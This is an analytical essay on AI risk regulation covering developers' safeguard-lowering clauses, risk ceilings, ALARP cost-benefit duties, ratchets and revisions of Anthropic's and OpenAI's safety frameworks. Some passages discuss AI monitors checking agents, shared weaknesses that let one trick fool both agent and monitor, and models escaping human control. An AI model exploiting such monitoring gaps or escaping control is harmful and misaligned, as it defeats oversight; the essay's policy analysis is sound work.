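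Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. By May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's April 2025 clause sets more conditions for lowering safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

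Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's framework includes this comparison in its definition of danger, since a model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with tools already available.

Anthropic argued that the risk it added would be "small", and OpenAI argued that a rival's release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This reasoning has some merit, because if a terrorist can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, blocking biology questions on a second model may mostly inconvenience biologists.

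But the argument requires the developer to know how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and what would happen if the developer lowered its own. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can find this out. Anthropic wasn't even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model with stronger protections in May 2025. The terrorist would also have to know about the unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The argument mostly fails for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more harm when more people use it. It also fails for loss of control, because two models that each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control create about twice the risk of one.

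Williams and colleagues also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies make a series of small increases in risk that each look harmless compared with the last. If every step adds 10 percent to the risk and becomes the baseline for the next, seven steps nearly double it. OpenAI partly guards against this by promising to remain more protective than its rival, a promise the Anthropic clause did not contain. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective company, but still lets it lower its safeguards close to the level of a reckless rival.

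An industry-wide ceiling has the opposite effect, because when one developer takes more risk, less is left for the others and they have to become more careful. That would be safer but unfair, and careful companies would soon object. Giving each developer a fixed share and penalizing any that exceed it avoids this problem, as long as the penalties work.

OpenAI's clause appears to be still in force, but that may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anterola and colleagues were still citing the clause in July, and they also used Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its category for cyberattacks, but it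 still calls safety "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers.

### How much of a gain a ceiling keeps

Trammell's model of a single developer shows a limitation of ceilings. With capability C and safety work S, a 5 percent ceiling on risk means that the chance of survival, e^(−C/S), must be at least 0.95. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

C ≤ −S · ln(0.95)

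or about 0.051 times S. The table compares this ceiling with no limit at all and with a fixed limit on capability, again for a developer with k = 1.

| Rule | S = 2 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | C = 1, risk 39% | C = 3, risk 53% |
| Risk at most 5% | C = 0.103, risk 5% | C = 0.205, risk 5% |
| Capability at most 0.103 | C = 0.103, risk 5% | C = 0.103, risk 2.5% |

At S = 2, the ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 39 percent to 5 percent. But when safety work doubles, the developer doubles its capability and the risk stays at 5 percent, so the offset is 100 percent, compared with about 178 percent without a ceiling. The offset can still exceed 100 percent if a developer starts below the ceiling and responds to new safety work by moving up to it, although the risk can't go above 5 percent.

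Whether this is a defect depends on how the government chose the 5 percent. If it judged that 5 percent best balanced danger and benefit, people now get twice the capability at a risk they had already accepted. If 5 percent was the most that people would tolerate, they would probably want some of the improvement used to lower the risk. That requires either a duty to keep reducing risk below the ceiling or a limit on capability.

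### Limiting capability

A fixed limit on capability keeps the whole safety gain, as the last row of the table shows, but it gives up benefits that may have become quite safe to pursue. People would also push harder to relax the limit as safety improved. A proposal from OpenAI tries to deal with this by letting the limit rise.

*People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, under the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal's two principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. To pass the first threshold, they would mainly have to show *monitorability*,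 meaning that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on this measure.

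Altman wrote that the limits could increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He may be right, depending on how quickly the limits rise. Altman said that the details "will matter a lot", and this rate is the most important of them. In Trammell's model, if the limit doubles whenever safety work doubles, it has the same effect as the 5 percent risk ceiling, and the whole gain goes into capability. If the limit rises by only half as much, from 0.103 to 0.154, the risk falls to 3.8 percent and half of the gain goes into lower risk. If the limit triples, the risk rises to 7.4 percent.

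Confidence can also grow faster than safety. If everyone wrongly believes that a worthless safeguard has raised S from 2 to 4, a limit based on confidence will let C rise from 0.103 to 0.205. The real risk would then be almost 10 percent. Requiring a demonstration of safeguards should help, provided it is hard to pass with a bad safeguard.

A limit based on perplexity would also miss changes in how people use a model, because perplexity measures only the model. A developer could leave a model's perplexity unchanged while running ten times as many copies, connecting them to payroll systems or training them to use new tools. The limit would slow the release of stronger models but do little about wider use. However, developers can measure perplexity early and often, and rivals could check each other's figures if they agreed on a test text.

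The proposal also depends on rivals joining in. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and its pause in September had a "real competitive cost". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies evidently see a reason to slow down, but neither has agreed to a common numerical ceiling on risk.

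### Estimating very small probabilities

The most serious objection to a risk ceiling is that nobody can tell whether a developer is below it. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this for now. AI has caused few disasters to learn from, engineers don't understand well why models fail, and the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of. A ceiling also gives developers an incentive to underestimate risk. If the ceiling is 1 percent, a company that estimates 1.1 percent would lose a product launch, so it has a strong reason to revise its estimate to 0.9 percent. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

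A developer that drops the ceiling still needs to estimate risk. Releasing a model means accepting some probability of disaster, whether or not the developer writes the number down. A developer that lowers its safeguards because doing so would not "meaningfully increase" the risk is also making an estimate. As Williams and colleagues point out, comparing risks is often easier than estimating the total. But this comparison requires facts about a rival's system that the rival may keep secret.

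A rough estimate is sometimes enough to rule out the most dangerous options, even if it leaves close cases to judgment. Anterola and colleagues start from a figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that whole range, they estimate that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. Their conclusion about restricted access, however, changes with the assumptions.

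Aviation engineers estimate how often an aircraft will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts, rather than by watching it for a billion hours. If three systems each fail in one hour out of a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together in one hour out of a billion. AI developers can similarly break a disaster into steps and ask a different group of experts how likely each step is. Using separate groups also makes it harder for anyone to steer the final number. Multiplying the rates is much less reliable when the parts can fail for the same reason. For example, an AI agent and the AI monitor that checks it may have learned from similar data, so a trick that fools one may fool the other.

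A ceiling is easier to enforce for common harms. A company can count how many of an agent's harmful actions get past the monitor, as long as someone audits a sample of those it let through, so it can enforce a ceiling of 20 a year today. It can also test for rarer failures, but the number of tests required grows quickly as the failures get rarer. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result holds only for tasks like the ones in the test. No realistic number of tests can establish that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million.

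For catastrophes, then, a developer should aim well below the ceiling to allow for its own mistakes. In the earlier example, a worthless safeguard led the developer to think S was 4 when it was really 2. If the developer had aimed for a risk of 2.5 percent, it would have chosen C = 0.101, and the real risk would have been 4.9 percent, just under the ceiling. Aiming for half the ceiling would have made up for overestimating S by a factor of two, so a developer should base its margin on how wrong its earlier estimates turned out to be.

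## Requiring further reduction below the ceiling

Under a 5 percent ceiling on risk, a developer can respond to every safety improvement by adding capability until the risk is back at 5 percent. A regulator that wants people to keep some of the improvement can add a duty to go on reducing risk below the ceiling. British law has long imposed such a duty on employers, which engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). It requires a company to adopt each further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

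### The mine owner's burden of proof

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which a miner's widow brought and the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground roadway secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure, according to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (*Edwards v National Coal Board*, 2017).

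In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", as a law digest's entry on the case quotes him.

A precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth may therefore still be required. The burden of proof also matters for AI because developers often can't say how likely a disaster is. Under this rule, a developer without good evidence about the risk can't justify leaving out the safeguard.

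Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the 1974 Act's general duties, unlike the mine owner's, don't let injured people sue. Regulators, chiefly the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), enforce them instead.

### Three bands of risk

A 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations divided risks into three bands (HSE, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the figures that the UK nuclear industry uses.

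| Band | Risk of death per plant per year | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

The top band works as a ceiling, and the duty to keep reducing risk applies mainly in the middle band. In the lowest band, a company can still offset a safety gain by taking on more risk. If a new safeguard cuts a risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, the company can expand its operations tenfold without leaving the band.

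The nuclear figures measure the risk to one person, so they are a poor guide to a disaster that could strike anyone. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 random people in a country of 60 million. Each resident's yearly risk is 1 in 60 million, well inside the lowest band. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, even the loosest limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite is 1 in a million a year. An AI regulator would therefore need bands for total harm as well as for the risk to each person.

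### Calculating how much a company must spend

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains how inspectors judge whether a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate. They divide the cost by the value of the harm the safeguard prevents. If the result is above a *disproportion factor*, the company may leave the safeguard out. The factor is at least 1 and rises with the risk, but HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely.

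In the AI system example, suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of the accident. Expected deaths would fall from 1 a year to 0.5, which saves five lives over ten years. In its checklist, HSE values each death prevented at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. That is about £2 million after allowing for inflation, so five lives are worth £10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must buy the safeguard if it costs up to £100 million. If wider use doubles the risk, the safeguard saves ten lives and the limit rises to £200 million.

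In practice, a regulator should put this risk in the unacceptable band, where no cost argument can justify it. If the yearly chance were 1 in a million, the same calculation would require the company to spend only £100,000. HSE's own example also gives a small figure. In it, a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

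For rare accidents, then, the calculation requires little spending unless the death toll would be enormous. If there were a 1 in a million chance each year that 10 million people would die, a safeguard that halved the risk would be compulsory at a cost of up to £1 billion. For smaller disasters, much of what the duty requires comes from another HSE rule, that companies can't use a cost calculation to avoid relevant good practice.

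HSE also restricts what a company may count as a cost. The company must subtract any money the safeguard saves it, and it can't include expensive features that the safeguard doesn't need. HSE doesn't consider the company's size or finances either, according to the UK's Ministry of Defence (2019). If a shutdown only postpones production, the company can count the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the income itself. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that delays a release by two months could not claim all of those months' sales as a cost if most customers would buy later. It would have a better claim for sales to customers it permanently lost to a rival.

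Uncertainty also counts against the company. HSE says some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the company's safeguard cost £250 million, that would be only 2.5 times the £100 million limit, which is within that uncertainty. The excess would not be a compelling reason to leave the safeguard out unless the company had used the extreme values of its inputs.

### What happens when use grows

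The calculation can be written as a formula. The company must spend up to

D × v × T × r × H

where H is the expected number of deaths a year without the safeguard, r is the share of them it prevents, T is the number of years, v is the value of preventing a death and D is the disproportion factor. In the example, 10 × £2 million × 10 × 0.5 × 1 gives £100 million.

Wider use raises H, so a safeguard that costs too much for a small product can become compulsory for a large one. At the original level of use, the company could refuse a safeguard that cost £150 million. It would have to buy the safeguard if use doubled, if researchers cut the price to £90 million, or if they improved it to prevent 90 percent of the deaths, which would raise the limit to £180 million.

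The duty is less reliable at preventing cuts to other safety work. Once the first safeguard has halved the risk, a second one that halves it again saves 2.5 lives instead of five, so the most the company must spend on it is £50 million. The company could then refuse a second safeguard that cost £80 million, even though it would have had to buy it without the first.

The biggest gap in ALARP is that it governs safeguards but largely leaves the scale of the activity up to the company. Suppose the company installs the first safeguard, which cuts expected deaths to 0.5 a year, and then expands until people use the system four times as much. Expected deaths rise to two a year, twice as many as before the safeguard. The company still complies if it has adopted every safeguard that is reasonably practicable at the new scale.

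A regulator could try to treat "don't expand" as a safeguard. At £2 million per death, preventing the 1.5 extra deaths a year is worth £3 million, or £30 million with a disproportion factor of 10. But HSE allows companies to count continuing production losses as a cost. If the expansion earns more than £30 million a year, the company can argue that giving it up would be grossly disproportionate. A successful AI product could easily earn that much.

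Trammell's model of a single developer gives a rough idea of how much of a safety gain the duty keeps. When the risk of catastrophe is small, it is about C/S, capability divided by safety work. Suppose a unit of safety work costs p and the harm from a catastrophe is worth V. The duty requires more safety work until the next unit costs D times its benefit, which happens when p = D·V·C/S². Solving for S and putting the result into C/S gives

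risk ≈ √(p·C/(D·V))

If the developer doubles its capability, the risk rises by 41 percent instead of 100 percent, because the duty also requires 41 percent more safety work. If the cost of safety work halves and capability stays the same, the risk falls by 29 percent. But if the developer responds to the lower cost by doubling its capability, the risk returns to its old level, an offset of 100 percent. Under ALARP, risk still grows with capability, though more slowly, so a ceiling is needed to stop the growth.

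### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act appeared to set a stricter duty than ALARP. For high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or education, it required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", without mentioning cost. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this wording would work badly and suggested ALARP as a compromise.

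Their evidence came from medical device regulation, where EU law already used the phrase. The international standard for device safety had treated it as similar to ALARP, but the Commission objected in 2010, and a revision ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so companies evidently kept weighing costs where the regulator wouldn't see it.

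Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the term means roughly current good practice in the industry. In AI, this could let the largest developers set their own standard. In 2023, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If all the leading developers did the same, the standard would fall.

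ALARP is open to the same objection, because HSE settles most cases by referring to good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes good practice as a consensus reached through discussion with stakeholders. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected groups to have a real say in such decisions for AI. Still, ALARP has the advantage that a regulator can ask why a developer has not gone beyond the industry norm, and the developer must then show gross disproportion. That is hard if a rival already uses the better safeguard and remains in business.

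The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, followed the European Parliament's wording and requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had thought this phrase would work only if regulators read it together with the references to reasonableness elsewhere in the Parliament's draft. Like the Commission's wording, the phrase doesn't mention cost, so companies may still do their cost calculations in private.

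### The same model can pass in one place and fail in another

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a system that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Three of the five researchers are affiliated with HSE. They trained the system and tested it on 246 images. It wrongly classified 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with gas pockets as sound.

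One analysis of weld inspection compared the cost of having an inspector check every image, at £350 per image, with that of a hybrid in which the inspector checks only images that the system flags for the more serious defects. The hybrid saves money on sound welds but occasionally misses a dangerous one. If cracks are the only defect, the hybrid is the better choice when more than 87.2 percent of the welds are sound. A company could therefore justify the hybrid on a well-built pipeline and then use it on a badly built one where the justification no longer holds.

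This comparison picks the option with the lowest expected cost and gives no extra weight to safety. With the same inputs, a disproportion factor of 10, which counts each failure at ten times its cost, raises the threshold from 87.2 percent to about 98.6 percent. The hybrid is then acceptable only if fewer than about 1 weld in 70 is cracked. With a factor of 1, the duty is no different from an ordinary business decision, so a developer that claims its risk is ALARP should state the factor it used.

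### Harms too large to price

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss ALARP as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of human extinction, the harm would appear infinitely severe. They suggest ALARP eases this problem, because a company could still release the model once further reductions in risk became grossly disproportionate.

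This reply fails if the harm really is infinite, because any reduction in its probability would then be worth an infinite amount and no cost could be disproportionate to it. Even with a finite value, the cost test would rule out almost no measures, and ALARP would amount to "as far as possible". If each of 8 billion lives is valued at £2 million, cutting the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a million is worth £16 billion a year, or £160 billion with a disproportion factor of 10.

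That may be the right answer for extinction, but it makes the probabilities far more important than the costs, and nobody can estimate those probabilities well. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty. A regulator can still use the three bands, which the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". The regulator could refuse a release when the danger could plausibly be unacceptable, and otherwise require the best safeguards that any developer has shown to work. But Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established standards that regulators in other industries rely on.

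### Arguments for removing safeguards

A company can also use the cost calculation to justify removing an existing safety measure, which safety engineers call "reverse ALARP". Suppose the company with the coding agent pays engineers £20 million over ten years to watch the agent overnight. After installing the monitor, the company estimates that the engineers now prevent only £1 million of harm. Their cost is 20 times the benefit, so the company proposes to dismiss them, and the monitor would then replace existing safety work instead of adding to it.

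HSE's checklist rules out some of these arguments. A company can't use a cost calculation to justify dropping good practice unless it demonstrates "unequivocally" that the alternative is at least as effective. Nor can it use one to avoid a specific legal requirement or justify an intolerable risk. AI has little settled practice for such a rule to protect, so a regulator could list the safeguards that developers already use and require the same proof before anyone drops one.

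Because "reasonably practicable" is vague, a government can also weaken the duty without amending the Act, by changing how regulators interpret the phrase. Many people in the industry told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government set up to review nuclear regulation, that current interpretations of ALARP encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. The complaint may be partly fair, since an open-ended duty can lead engineers to add safeguards of little value. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce later recommended that the government issue formal directions to regulators on what ALARP means. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and published nine principles for applying ALARP and a related environmental standard.

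### Acting before the accident

The Court of Appeal decided *Edwards* after the miner had died. After a catastrophe that killed thousands, a court ruling would do little for the victims, and the prospect of one may not worry a company that expects to be bankrupt by then. But HSE inspectors judge proposed measures as well as existing ones, so they can demand another safeguard before anyone gets hurt.

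An AI regulator would need the same power, and staff who can check a developer's figures. The amount a developer must spend is proportional to the risk it estimates, so a developer that understates the risk tenfold also cuts its required spending tenfold. The developer's burden of proof is useful only if someone enforces it before release.

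## Making requirements tighten over time and hard to loosen

A risk ceiling or a duty to reduce risk preserves a safety gain only while it is in force. Developers write most AI safety rules for themselves, and they have the strongest reason to rewrite a rule when it is about to delay a product. A *ratchet* is a rule that people can tighten but can't loosen, or can loosen only by a harder procedure. Some ratchets only forbid loosening, while others also tighten, either on a schedule or whenever safeguards improve. Each design has a precedent outside AI.

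### Ratchets for rivers, cars and refrigerators

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river and must renew it at least every five years. In 1987 Congress added an "anti-backsliding" provision, which generally stops the regulator from setting a weaker limit at renewal. The regulator may still weaken a limit if it made a technical mistake, if new information would have justified a weaker limit from the start, or if the factory ran the required treatment equipment properly and still couldn't comply. Even then, the new limit can't be weaker than current national standards or cause the river to violate its water quality standard.

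Another exception covers factories that have made major alterations or additions, so one that expands may get a looser limit. Under a similar exception, an AI developer could ask for a higher limit on harmful actions because it had signed up more customers, which is the offset the rule should prevent.

The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro found in 2019 that the share of US waters unfit for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. But the Act also paid for sewage plants and introduced the first national discharge standards, so it is hard to say how much the ban on loosening contributed to this.

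Euro NCAP, a European organization that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, tightens its tests on a schedule. It announces new tests years ahead so that manufacturers can design for them. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mostly because the same car faced stricter tests. Manufacturers are free to ignore the ratings, but buyers read them. A Swedish study of real crashes, published in 2010, found that people in five-star cars were about two-thirds less likely to die than people in two-star cars, with a wide margin of error. The study compared only people who were in crashes, so it doesn't account for any extra crashes caused by drivers taking more risks in safer cars.

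Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1999, raises its efficiency requirements as products improve. For refrigerators, the government starts with the most efficient model on the market, allows for likely improvements, and sets a target that each manufacturer's refrigerators must meet, on average across sales, some years later. Japan's energy ministry reported that refrigerator efficiency improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, when it had expected about 30 percent. Some of that improvement would have happened without the program, and the gap between the expected and actual improvement suggests that manufacturers could have met a harder target.

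The program's fuel economy standards for cars also produced an offset. They let heavier cars burn more fuel, and the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated in 2018 that manufacturers responded by adding an average of 110 kilograms to about a tenth of Japanese vehicles. A heavier car is more dangerous to whoever it hits. If an AI rule set looser limits for some category of model, developers would likewise have a reason to move their models into that category.

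### How a tightening limit shares the gain

In Trammell's model of a single developer, a 5 percent limit on risk let the developer double its capability when safety work doubled, and the risk stayed at 5 percent. A ban on loosening wouldn't change that, because nobody loosened anything. To keep some of the gain, the limit has to fall. With a permitted risk of 3.5 percent, the highest capability at S = 4 is

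C = −4 · ln(0.965) = 0.143

Capability therefore rises about 39 percent, from 0.103 to 0.143, and the risk falls from 5 percent to 3.5 percent. If capability had stayed at 0.103, the risk would have fallen to 2.5 percent, so the rise in capability offsets about 39 percent of the expected safety gain.

The table compares the designs when safety work doubles and when it stalls.

| Rule | Safety work stays at S = 2 | Safety work rises to S = 4 |
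|---|---|---|
| Limit stays at 5% | C = 0.103, risk 5% | C = 0.205, risk 5% |
| Limit falls to 3.5% on a fixed date | C = 0.071, risk 3.5% | C = 0.143, risk 3.5% |
| Limit falls to 3.5% only if S reaches 4 | C = 0.103, risk 5% | C = 0.143, risk 3.5% |

A fixed schedule lowers the risk even if safety research makes no progress, but in that case the developer has to cut capability by 31 percent and will lobby hard against the date. A limit tied to progress avoids that opposition, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's proposed capability limits. If everyone comes to believe that S is 4 because of a worthless safeguard, the real risk rises to 6.9 percent while the permitted risk falls.

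The 3.5 percent figure is roughly 5 percent divided by the square root of 2. If the limit keeps falling at that rate, another doubling of safety work lowers the risk to 2.5 percent and raises capability to 0.203. Over the two doublings, the developer's capability doubles while the risk to everyone else halves. A government could lower the limit faster or more slowly, but if it uses the whole gain to reduce risk, the developer has little commercial reason to pay for the next improvement.

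### The ratchet effect

Economists noticed this problem in Soviet factories, where planners raised the quota of any manager who exceeded it. Managers learned to hold output down. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), Martin Weitzman worked out how much such a rule weakens the incentive to do well. Suppose a firm earns b for each unit by which it beats its target, and the planner then closes a share λ (lambda) of the gap between the target and the firm's result each year. If the interest rate is r, an extra unit is worth only

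b / (1 + λ/r)

In the coding agent example, suppose the company has a yearly limit on harmful actions and earns a $1,000 bonus for each action it is under the limit. Each year, the regulator moves the limit halfway to the latest result. Preventing one more harmful action this year earns the company $1,000 now but reduces its bonus by $500 next year, $250 the year after, and so on. At 10 percent interest, those losses are worth $833 today, so the company gains $167, a sixth of what it would gain if the limit were fixed.

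The effect is weaker for a company that cares little about the future. If a close race makes a dollar next year worth only 50 cents to the company today, r is 1 and the company keeps two-thirds of the reward. So the most reckless developers may be the least likely to hide a good safeguard for this reason, though they may also be the least likely to develop one.

Weitzman treated the planner's rule as given. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, models a planner that learns from the firm's behavior and can't promise to ignore what it learns. A low-cost firm may then imitate a high-cost one to avoid a tougher target. Similarly, a developer that found a cheap way to catch 99 percent of harmful actions might install a monitor that caught 92 percent and tell the regulator that anything better was impractical.

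Basing the standard on the best performer reduces this problem, because a company that hides its own improvement may still face a higher standard when a rival improves. A company may even want its improvement to become compulsory. OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it uses. If only OpenAI has to use this extra computing power, its rivals gain an advantage, which they would lose if a regulator required monitoring of the same quality from everyone.

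Competition seems to help more generally. In laboratory experiments published in 2011, Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval found that workers held back a lot of effort when their employer could raise its demands, but hardly held back when employers or workers had to compete. But a small group of companies can agree not to compete. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a regulator that relies on the best performer also needs to watch for collusion and test safeguards from universities and smaller firms.

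Fixing the schedule in advance removes the ratchet effect, provided the regulator doesn't revise the schedule when a company does well. A regulator can also let a company that invents a better safeguard benefit from it for a while, for example by applying the stricter limit to its rivals first. AI is probably changing too fast for a ten-year schedule, so a two- or three-year schedule followed by a review based on the best performer seems a sensible compromise.

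### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Developers have sometimes tightened their commitments and sometimes loosened them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes its first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In effect, Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards were inadequate.

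The second version, from October 2024, kept that promise but relaxed some of the rules around it. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In one area, Anthropic had also failed to show that its tests left the required safety margin for models with six times the effective computing power, and it replaced that requirement with informal estimates. It said that these lapses posed minimal risk and that rushing made tests worse. That is plausible, but in both cases the company missed a requirement and then weakened it.

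In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the model's filters, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model hardly changed the risk. An outsider might accept this argument and still wonder whether the upcoming release prompted the change.

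Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen". The remaining promise to delay applies mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably safe.

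The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to set public safety goals, on which it grades itself. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as hundreds of paid outside testers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. The early finish may reflect good research or the ratchet effect, since a company that grades itself in public has a reason to set goals it can reach.

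Critics disagree about whether dropping the promise was dishonest or frank. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements harder to reach, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. In a second post, he adds that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so it is a plan that outsiders have to trust the company to carry out. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI is more sympathetic. It prefers honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

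Anthropic tested that trust within months. On July 8, 2026, it revised the definition of its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Under the new definition, the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it had always meant the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but had found that hard to define.

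METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models Anthropic had a week later, on July 15, had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

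In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to stop unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The current version, as changed in February, requires Anthropic to carry out a list of security and monitoring plans and submit heavily redacted risk reports to outside review, but it requires a delay only in the competitive situations described above.

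### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document" and used it to grade models on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the framework's four risk levels to two. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI also began publishing separate reports on how well its safeguards work.

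OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to other policies, such as the company's limits on political campaigning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the old Critical level had covered a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, a danger that other policies might not address. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure more sensible but said the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. A ban on loosening would have been hard to apply to this revision, which made some requirements clearer and removed another. Someone would have had to judge each requirement separately to keep OpenAI from trading one danger against another.

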